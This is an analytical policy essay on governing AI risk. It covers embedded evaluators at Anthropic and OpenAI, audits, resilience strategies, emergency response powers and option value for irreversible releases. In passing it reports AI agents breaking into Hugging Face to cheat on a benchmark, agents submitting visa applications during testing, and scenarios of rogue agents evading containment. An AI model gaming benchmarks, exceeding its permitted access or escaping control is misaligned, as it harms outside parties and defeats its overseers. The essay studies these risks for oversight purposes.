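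In Illinois, auditors and the developers they audit cannot have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, and they must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material breach of the rules. The developer must publish a copy of the report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

Such an audit can reveal that a company skipped tests it had promised to run or ignored its own thresholds. It may not reveal that the thresholds were too high, because the auditor judges compliance with the Act, which lets each developer choose its own thresholds. The fines are also small, capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just large enough to be covered, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue.

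### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can learn from documents what a company has chosen or been required to write down, but its staff may know much more. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work inside the company. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The six cannot see customer data, privileged legal exchanges or, in general, model architecture. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can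 require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

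OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that demanding tests do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Conventional tests mainly address the second claim. Checking the others requires training data, internal records and access to monitoring systems, which an outsider testing a finished product would not have.

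These terms are narrower than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but points out that OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs, which is less than an employee has. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

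Independence is also a problem. Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

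Employees must also feel free to talk to outside evaluators, because those who fear dismissal will say less. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

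Reformists can treat all these weaknesses as arguments for legislation. In September, six companies signed the White House accord, promising to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary, as are both companies' arrangements. A law could set minimum access, protect staff who speak to evaluators, and stop a company from ending an assessment that was going badly.

### What monitoring costs

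Expert evaluators cost little compared with the revenue of the industry they examine. Fifty of them at $500,000 a year each would cost $25 million, which is 5 per cent of revenue for the smallest developer subject to the main duties in California and Illinois, and a trivial sum for the largest developers. Illinois also charges large developers for administering its Act, so taxpayers need not pay for it.

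Continuous monitoring of AI systems can be a substantial expense even for a company that can easily afford a few evaluators, as the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring shows. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide, but that figure covers more than monitoring.

A harder problem is paying evaluators while keeping them independent. Most are non-profits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they need a viable business model. Fees from the companies they assess give them a reason to be lenient, while donations may not grow as fast as the work. A compulsory levy on developers, paid to a public body that chooses the evaluators, would address both problems. Illinois already charges a levy to cover administration but lets each developer choose its own auditor.

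Even with funding, expertise takes time to build. Bova and colleagues argue that a late start makes monitoring more expensive, because testers have to achieve the same coverage in less time and with less knowledge of how fast the danger is growing. If they are right, governments should pay for training and test design before the need is urgent.

### Dangers that nobody listed

Critics object that tests find only the dangers they are designed to find. More money can improve coverage of a known danger, but the scale in the Teesside equations exists only after someone has decided which danger to measure. Even then, results may not carry over to ordinary use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested.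 Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, adds that results vary more when testing moves from single models to groups of interacting agents.

Reformists have a good reply in incident reports, which can reveal dangers that nobody had listed. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. A benchmark score measures hacking skill and would not by itself have shown that the agents would attack an outside company to raise their scores. Investigators learned that by studying the incident. METR proposes investigating such incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and examining the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, which can show whether a failure was isolated or part of a wider pattern.

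Embedded evaluators may be able to spot unexpected problems before anyone is harmed. A person who reads internal records and hears what worries the staff can notice something odd without having designed a test for it. How much they notice will depend on their instructions. Apollo's team has four months to check four claims, whereas METR is free to report on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, which leaves more room for the unexpected.

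The case for better monitoring is weaker where no small failures precede a large one, because incident reports would then arrive too late. It also fails for developers that refuse access to evaluators, and for open-weight models that users modify after release. California's legislators acknowledged part of this gap in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the technological frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

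## The case for resilience

More testing gives little protection against a danger that nobody has listed, or against an open-weight model that users alter after its last test. Advocates of resilience look for defences that would still work in those cases. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made an early argument for such defences in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it, with resilience, which means coping with a danger once it has appeared, even if nobody expected it, and learning from the experience.

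### When prediction is worth relying on

Anticipation works only if people know a great deal beforehand. In *Anticipation versus Resilience*, Wildavsky listed the conditions that make it the better strategy: "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated." These resemble the steps of a timely warning, and Betts thought that leaders tend to fail at the last one.

Resilience has different requirements, which Wildavsky and Wildavsky list in *Risk and Safety* as wealth, knowledge, energy, communication and the capacity to organise. People can use these general resources to deal with problems they did not foresee.

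The choice between anticipation and resilience therefore depends on how predictable the danger is and how well people know what to do about it. Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when both predictability and knowledge are high, according to a review of his book (Short, 1990, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*).

| | People know what to do | People do not know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is predictable** | Anticipation | More resilience, less anticipation |
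| **The danger is hard to predict** | More resilience, less anticipation | Resilience |

In the mixed cases he still leaned towards resilience, because preventive measures chosen with poor knowledge can do more harm than good and can deprive society of the benefits of a new technology. An AI capability that nobody has imagined belongs in the bottom right cell. Theft of a model's weights is closer to the top left, since developers can foresee it and know a good deal about computer security.

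In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) conceded that relying on resilience alone would overload society's ability to respond. He proposed guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and keeping enough resources in reserve to deal with the rest. Trying to prevent every conceivable harm would use up those reserves. He also wanted energy to come from several sources, so that trouble with one would not be ruinous, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry.

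Short accepted much of this but thought Wildavsky went too far. Governments had improved public health partly by monitoring it extensively, and Short doubted that they would have done so under Wildavsky's preferred policies. He also objected that Wildavsky added up society's gains and losses without much regard for who bears them. For example, a society may learn from a cyberattack on a hospital, but the patients are the ones harmed.

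### Stopping harm after a capability has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) identifies where society could intervene once a dangerous AI capability is available. It defines "adaptation" as measures that reduce the expected harm without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. The paper compares this to building flood defences rather than cutting carbon emissions, and notes that adaptation receives an estimated 27 per cent of the money in climate policy.

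On one account, harm from AI develops in five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Safeguards inside a model and limits on its release act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three, through avoidance, defence and remedy.

Their running example is spear phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write such messages to employees of an arms manufacturer so that he can break into its computers and sell its designs to a foreign state.

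- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder or more costly to attempt. The company can make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find, and governments can create a credible threat of punishment.
- **Defence** makes a given attack less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff, flag suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval.
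- **Remedy** limits the damage after a theft. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer receives misleading information. Governments can make it less attractive for employees with unwritten expertise to go and work for the buyer.

None of these measures requires knowing which model wrote the messages, or whether a model wrote them. They need preparation, though, because false documents are useful only if they are on the server before the thief gains access.

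Bernardi and colleagues recommend choosing such measures through a continuous cycle of three steps: identify and assess the risks, identify and assess possible responses, then put the best ones in place and measure how well they work. They define resilience as society's capacity to carry out this cycle. Resilience therefore depends partly on monitoring, because the cycle begins when someone recognises a risk. They accept this, and note that earlier information leaves more time to respond. But resilience depends on monitoring less than an if-then commitment does. Somebody had to think of phishing to build an email filter, but the filter can then stop an attack that nobody predicted.

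### Many barriers instead of one

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience central to their approach to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a model often cannot detect misuse, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts the model does not have. A request to write a persuasive email may look the same whether the email is for advertising or phishing. The main defences therefore have to be outside the model, in email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, secure operating systems and staff training. Defenders developed these against human attackers and can strengthen them against attackers who use AI.

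In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they extend the argument to biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in the controls. In cybersecurity, they credit better patching (repairing known software flaws) and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws) with helping to counter earlier internet attacks. They now recommend extending bounties beyond technology companies' products and using AI-assisted test attacks to find weaknesses in the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

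Wildavsky would have called DNA screening anticipation, because it is meant to prevent harm. It still counts as hedging, since a supplier can screen orders without being warned that a particular model has become dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast these spread-out defences with attempts to keep powerful models in few hands, which rely on a single chokepoint. A simple calculation shows the benefit of spreading defences out. Suppose a single barrier stops 95 per cent of attacks when it works but has a 20 per cent chance of failing completely, perhaps because someone leaks a model's weights. On average, 24 per cent of attacks get through. Now suppose an attacker has to pass three weaker barriers. Each has the same 20 per cent chance of failing completely, but stops only half of the attacks that reach it when it works. On average, about 22 per cent get through. The averages are close, but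 the chance of having no protection falls from 20 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

The numbers are illustrative, and the last one holds only if the barriers fail independently. Short raises the same concern about backup systems in general. If a company's email filter, browser and access controls all run on the same flawed software, one attack may defeat all three. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the danger of such uniformity and cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

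They sort proposals for resilience into four groups, and say three contain "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. These policies include protecting the free press, bringing technical expertise into government, building defences against known risks, and helping defenders to adopt AI. The list also includes early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so their programme overlaps a good deal with the reformist one.

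The fourth group is more contentious. It includes encouraging competition through open-weight models and making AI widely available for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously because they consider that danger speculative. A government that takes the danger more seriously can adopt only the other three groups. Open release is also hard to reverse, so it fits poorly in a hedging strategy.

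### The precedent of automated bug-finding

The May 2026 essay's main evidence that society can absorb a dangerous new capability comes from software security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, while symbolic execution engines analyse the paths a program could take to work out which inputs would cause errors.

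Attackers could download these bug-finding tools for free, yet the tools came to be used mainly for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan say this happened because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test and because the cyberdefence industry paid for much of the tools' development. They argue that if society has already adapted to superhuman bug-finding, people who want extraordinary restrictions on language models should explain why the models' additional capability is different.

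Kapoor and Narayanan accept that earlier changes in computer security caused harm, and they think government action might have reduced it. When viruses and worms first spread across the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

The precedent is good evidence that publishing a tool for finding flaws need not favour attackers. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because a fuzzer only reports a flaw and someone still has to turn the report into an attack, while an agent can do both. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after the essay appeared. As AI automates the work of turning flaws into attacks, attackers can move faster, but hospitals and small firms may still take weeks to install a repair.

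Developers can help by giving defenders the best models first. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders could then find and repair flaws before attackers get models capable of exploiting them. This works if

head start ≥ time to find the flaw + time to repair it + time for users to install the repair.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the leading models by a few months at most. AI can shorten the first two periods on the right, but the third depends on thousands of organisations, many of which have few technical staff.

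### What funders have promised

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the pledge had no time frame.

The foundation made a more definite commitment in March 2026, when it promised to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* says the money will cover life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes, but gives no separate figure for resilience. A billion dollars is still about 130 times the $7.6 million the foundation gave away in 2024. At $1 billion a year, however, the full pledge would take 25 years to spend.

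Some of the money may go to work that Bernardi and colleagues would not call adaptation. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme includes independent testing and research on safer models, as well as biosecurity and the protection of children who use AI. The biosecurity plans come closest to a hedge. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives priority to defences that do not depend on identifying a particular pathogen, and mentions protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures. Cleaner indoor air would also help against a natural epidemic, so the money would not be wasted if no terrorist ever used AI to make a weapon.

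The foundation's wealth is mostly a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI. Observer valued the stake at around $130 billion in March 2026. If OpenAI's value fell, the foundation would have less money to protect society from the company's products. Public funding would not depend on OpenAI's value in this way. Bernardi and colleagues report that two American government research agencies, DARPA for defence and ARPA-H for health, had already invested in protecting infrastructure by 2024 because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws.

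### Why governments have done so little

Kapoor and Narayanan raise the main practical objection to their own proposal. A president can restrict AI companies alone, but resilience requires legislators to pass laws and provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to get information quickly to the organisations that need it. They say the American federal government is not known for doing these things well, and blame decades of accumulating veto points and procedural rules. Even on measures with broad support, such as transparency and audits, they had seen no concrete federal action by May 2026. They praise early industry efforts, including OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, but call them insufficient for the schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies that are most exposed.

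Spreading defences across society also creates a problem that the calculation about barriers leaves out. Several barriers in front of one hospital reinforce each other, but they don't protect the hospital in the next town. If a thousand hospitals each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, about ten will suffer one, and attackers can look for the weakest. A government therefore has to pay for protection in many places, including those least able to organise it themselves.

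Societies have been slow to adapt in the past. Bernardi's plain-language account, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, uses road safety as a success story. Seatbelts, airbags, better-designed cars, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving brought road deaths down from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept rising. But complaints about car safety did not peak until 1965, after decades of deaths. Action on smoking also took decades, even after people widely understood its dangers. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI will create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some of the damage could be permanent.

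Governments may need a reason to act that does not depend on a disaster. Jackson (2026) proposes national advantage in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, and argues that countries should compete over the benefits of AI net of the damage. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from advanced AI and loses 40 to accidents and misuse. A second country starts two years later with the same gains but loses only 25. Its total net gain catches up ten years after the first country started, and then pulls ahead. These figures are illustrative, and Jackson's own scenarios are also hypothetical. His argument gives even a government that doubts the worst dangers a reason to invest in resilience, though ten years is a long time for a politician facing an election in four years to wait.

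## Response capacity prepared before an emergency

Response capacity consists of the people, powers, plans and equipment that allow quick action once an emergency has begun, such as a team that can find the system behind a cyberattack and switch it off within hours. Resilience, such as a hospital's ability to keep working through the attack, takes years to build because thousands of hospitals, firms and agencies have to improve their own defences. Governments and AI companies can build response capacity in far fewer places.

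Gruetzemacher (2026) draws a similar line in a framework for incidents in which an AI system escapes human control. He uses "response" for containing the system and neutralising the threat, and "resilience" for preparing infrastructure and institutions beforehand. The two overlap, since the institutions that respond also need preparation. But resilient systems limit harm even before anyone notices the attack, while responders can start only once someone has detected it. They can do so by detecting the harm itself, which is usually easier to see than a hidden capability. Disease is a partial exception because it can spread for weeks before doctors recognise it. After a RAND exercise on biological threats, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, proposed stronger biological surveillance.

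Speed matters most when harm grows by spreading. Suppose an attack has reached 100 computer systems when someone notices it, and the number keeps doubling at a steady rate until responders stop it. Then

systems affected = 100 × 2^(response time / doubling time).

Consider a hypothetical attack that has reached 100 systems and doubles that number every six hours. If the response takes three days, the attack reaches about 410,000 systems. If it takes one day, the attack reaches 1,600. Resilience also limits the damage. If better-protected systems slow the doubling time to 12 hours, the attack reaches only 6,400 systems even with a three-day response. When a warning does come before the harm, it can come an hour later for each hour that preparation cuts from the response time.

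### Who takes charge

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by an aid worker with five years in emergency response, asks which body can declare an international AI emergency, how people will get reliable information amid a flood of fakes, and how governments will reach each other if their usual channels break down. Officials who have to settle these questions on the first day of an emergency will lose much of that day.

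Britain has general arrangements for crises of any kind, which the UK government describes in *The Amber Book*. Since July 2024 a single ministerial committee has also overseen longer-term preparation, according to the government's response to the UK's Covid-19 inquiry. General arrangements save time, but someone must still decide when an AI incident is serious enough to activate them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

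*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event that would kill at least dozens of people or cause at least billions of dollars of damage. This is a reasonable measure of severity but a poor trigger for an emergency response. An attack that had reached only 1,600 systems might have done little damage and still be a day or two from disaster, so a good trigger has to account for how fast an incident is growing.

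In October 2026, the United States gave the job of coordination to a new body, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It held its first official meeting on 15 October, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in February 2027. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, will build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other problems. The force's charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, and members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting.

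A year earlier CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had named incident response as one of three capacities the federal government needed, and complained that the administration's AI plan left open who had authority to do what. The new body has not yet settled that question. *AI security policy*, from the non-profit The Future Society, warns that "reporting is not response", because no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. California's usual 15-day reporting deadline would also be useless against the attack in the example above.

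The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors may deter some misuse, but they cannot stop an attack that is under way.

### Powers for the first day

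A responsible body also needs the legal power to act. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed three emergency powers, which the law firm Burges Salmon summarises in *Preparing for AI emergencies*. During a crisis, the government could obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions, and restrict access to their models if necessary. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. The centre wanted these provisions in a British AI bill, which Parliament has not passed.

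Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency, but its drafters did not have AI in mind. The UK government (2026) has asked for views on a coming review of the Act. The review would be a natural time to decide whether ministers could use the Act to order a data centre to disconnect a model.

The European Commission could restrict or recall a model. The AI Act normally gives the provider at least ten working days to be heard first, although the Commission can skip the hearing in urgent cases. Nobody yet knows how quickly it could use this exception. A recall also has little effect on an open-weight model.

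### Finding the cause and stopping the system

RAND has run a series of exercises to test how officials might use such powers. Participants play the committee of senior officials who would advise the American president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of one scenario, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

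Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. A government might retaliate against China, hunt for terrorists, or ask China for help against a rogue AI, and the wrong choice could be worse than delay. Many also thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that if a rogue AI was responsible, it might have spread too far for any effective response. They prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber evidence, stronger critical infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

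Four discussions can provide some evidence about how officials make decisions, such as the disagreement over blame, but they cannot show whether a containment method works. The pessimism about containment is a judgment by participants who faced a scenario in which the agents had already spread widely.

To analyse an emergency quickly, investigators need to have security clearances, secure access to company logs, and enough knowledge of the models to interpret those logs before it begins. FAS's briefing for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, recommends arranging surge capacity, meaning extra people or resources that a government can call on in a crisis. This could include computing power reserved by contract, since investigators may need it when an attack has disabled commercial data centres. Governments could also stockpile spare equipment and offline copies of essential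 software, as they stockpile medicines for epidemics.

Once investigators know which system is responsible, someone has to stop it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cancel users' access, cut the network connection and halt the program. To do this quickly, the developer needs a current list of every place the model runs, and staff on duty who can stop it without waiting for an executive's approval. Hospitals and other customers need a way to carry on without the model, or the shutdown will cause another emergency.

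These methods work only while the developer still controls the computers. Somani and her co-authors warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem, and that ordinary firewalls and malware detectors may not be enough. They recommend preparing rapid, flexible containment measures and practising the steps for raising the alarm. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, which retells a Vox article, lists the drastic options that remain: using one AI to destroy another, shutting down the internet, and setting off a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. Michael Vermeer, a RAND researcher who also worked on the robot insurgency exercise, says the world is unprepared for a malicious AI spread across the globe.

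People may also respond too slowly, even with a good plan. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex systems with little slack, operators may struggle to understand a failure, let alone respond to it. AI agents act faster than the systems Perrow studied. For the fastest failures, companies would have to install automatic cut-offs in advance and have people decide when to reconnect.

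### Contact lines between companies and states

An attack that starts with one company's model may soon affect another's. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Think Digital Partners, 2026) describes a British report on AI and disinformation that recommends new channels for sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. These channels need named contacts and agreed rules on confidential information. Otherwise, lawyers will spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about what the company can disclose.

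Contact between states matters because blame can be hard to assign, as RAND's participants found. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries, and says it is unclear how the other government would show that it had not ordered an attack. A channel lets that government deny ordering one within minutes, although the denial would carry more weight with logs that the other side could check.

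In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the channel. The two presidents met on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

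A working channel can also close when the two sides most need it. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the countries agreed to restore it, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says they then made little use of it. The think tank Chatham House recommends building several kinds of contact, including diplomatic back-channels and networks of technical experts. It also proposes drafting agreements in advance, ready for governments to sign when a crisis makes them willing. Engineers might keep talking after a quarrel closes a link between defence ministries, though either government could order its own to stop.

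### What vaccine platforms bought

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) borrows from pandemic planning and other fields where experts prepare without knowing exactly what is coming. The Covid-19 vaccines show how much time such preparation can save.

Before 2020, the fastest vaccine to be developed, for mumps, had taken about four years. Messenger-RNA vaccines could be faster because developers keep most of the materials and the manufacturing process, and change the genetic instructions to suit the new virus. American government scientists had also studied MERS, a relative of the COVID-19 virus discovered in 2012, and had worked out how to stabilise the protein that a vaccine would target.

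Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December and began giving it to the public on 8 December. By then, countries had reported more than 1.5 million deaths.

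Preparation cut the design stage to days and the whole process to less than eleven months. Most of the remaining time went on trials and manufacturing, which the platform shortened much less. In an AI emergency, too, the slowest step will limit how quickly people can respond. If officials need a week to establish who can order a company to shut down a model, it helps little that the company can do it in ten minutes.

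The scientists were also lucky that the new virus belonged to a family they knew. An AI emergency may be less familiar, so governments should start with the parts of a response that most emergencies would require, such as authority to give orders, the means to cut off computing power, and investigators with access to logs.

### Keeping capacity alive and under control

Unused response capacity decays, much as Betts said intelligence reforms do. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the US government distributed most of the high-filtration masks in its national stockpile, and it had not replaced them when Covid-19 arrived. The capacity to respond to AI emergencies would decay faster than a stock of masks, because a shutdown procedure written for one model may not work on its successor a few months later.

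Exercises slow this decay, and ordinary work may do so more cheaply. If AI incidents become as routine as Jackson expects, a response team can stay in practice by investigating small ones. The Super Intelligence Force began with a small case in which Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications during testing. Senior officials still need exercises, because small cases won't give them practice at decisions that only a president or cabinet can make.

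The danger of abuse is harder to deal with. A government that can restrict a model at short notice could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and one that can demand information could obtain users' private conversations. A declared emergency can also last longer than its cause. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 45 years later.

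Britain's Civil Contingencies Act has some protection against this. Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and within seven days if Parliament does not approve them. But when Covid-19 came, instead of using the Act, the government asked Parliament for the Coronavirus Act, which gave ministers broad new powers and passed in less than a week. A country that chooses not to write emergency powers in advance may therefore still create them during the emergency, with less scrutiny.

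Officials also don't need a new law to press companies to act. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says that after the visa incident his side immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and repair their systems. The instruction seems reasonable, but informal pressure is harder for a company to challenge in court than a formal order. These examples are a reason to write the powers beforehand, with a short time limit, legislative approval and court review. The limits should be strictest on the power to cut off access, because mistakenly shutting down a model that hospitals use does far more damage than mistakenly requesting logs.

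## Irreversibility and quasi-option value

A response team can shut down a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it cannot recall trained parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. Since the 1970s, economists have studied irreversible decisions, starting with whether governments should build on land that they could never restore. They found that keeping a choice open has a value of its own if people expect to learn something useful before they have to choose. Supporters of precaution use this argument to hold back risky technology, while opponents of regulation use it against new laws.

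Two papers founded the theory. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that when an activity's environmental costs are uncertain, in some important cases the uncertainty lowers its net benefit, so an efficient policy would restrict it somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future value with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome.

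### A step that nobody can undo

Suppose a government must decide whether a developer may publish a powerful model's weights now or must wait a year. Nobody can reverse publication. In arbitrary units, publication yields 10 in the first year. After that, it yields 50 if the model turns out to be safe (probability 0.8) or loses 150 if the model turns out to be dangerous (probability 0.2). These numbers and the variations on them below are illustrative.

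The later period is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 = 10 on average, so

deploying now = 10 + 10 = 20.

If the government waits a year and learns nothing, it gives up the first 10 and then faces the same gamble, which is worth 10. On that comparison it should deploy now. But if researchers use the year to find out whether the model is dangerous, the government can allow publication only if the model is safe:

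waiting with learning = 0.8 × 50 = 40.

Waiting now beats deploying by 20, although the model and its risks are the same as before.

Quasi-option value is the value of the information expected to arrive later, given that nobody has yet taken the irreversible step. Here it is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it (40 − 10 = 30), which equals the expected loss that the information lets the government avoid (0.2 × 150 = 30).

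Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the concept as a hidden tax that corrects a common mistake. A government that forgets it will learn more compares 20 for deploying with 10 for waiting, and deploys. If it first subtracts 30 from the value of deploying, it compares −10 with 10 and correctly waits.

Deploying now can be the right choice even when the quasi-option value is positive. If publication yielded 35 in the first year, deploying now would be worth 45, and the government should go ahead even though the quasi-option value was still 30. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which people should then weigh against its costs in the usual way.

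Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related theory of business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that can build a factory now or later has a "real option", a right but not a duty to invest, and building the factory uses up that option. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, quotes their conclusion that the lost option is part of the cost of investing. In the example, the government gains 20 by deploying but gives up an option worth 40.

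Sources use similar names for two different quantities. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the best immediate decision, which is 40 − 20 = 20 in the example. Fisher and Hanemann's figure of 30 is the value of the information to a government that waits, whether or not waiting is the best choice.

### News that may come too late

So far the news has always arrived before the government has to decide. Let q be the probability that it does. If it doesn't, the government faces the original gamble a year late, so

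waiting = 40q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 30q.

This exceeds 20 only if q is greater than one third. As long as the gamble is worth taking on average, the general rule is that waiting pays if

q > benefit lost by waiting / quasi-option value.

The argument for waiting therefore depends on information arriving in time. People who distrust warnings cannot use quasi-option value to justify waiting, because if q is zero, a year's delay loses 10 and gains nothing. The OECD makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve.

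All the steps of a timely warning have to succeed within the year. If researchers have a 60 per cent chance of finding the danger in time, and the government has a 50 per cent chance of believing them, q is 0.3. Waiting is then worth 19, slightly less than deploying.

Waiting may not be enough to gain information. Fisher and Hanemann point out that people usually have to spend money and effort to learn, for instance by starting a research programme. A pause in AI development during which nobody studies the danger has a quasi-option value close to zero.

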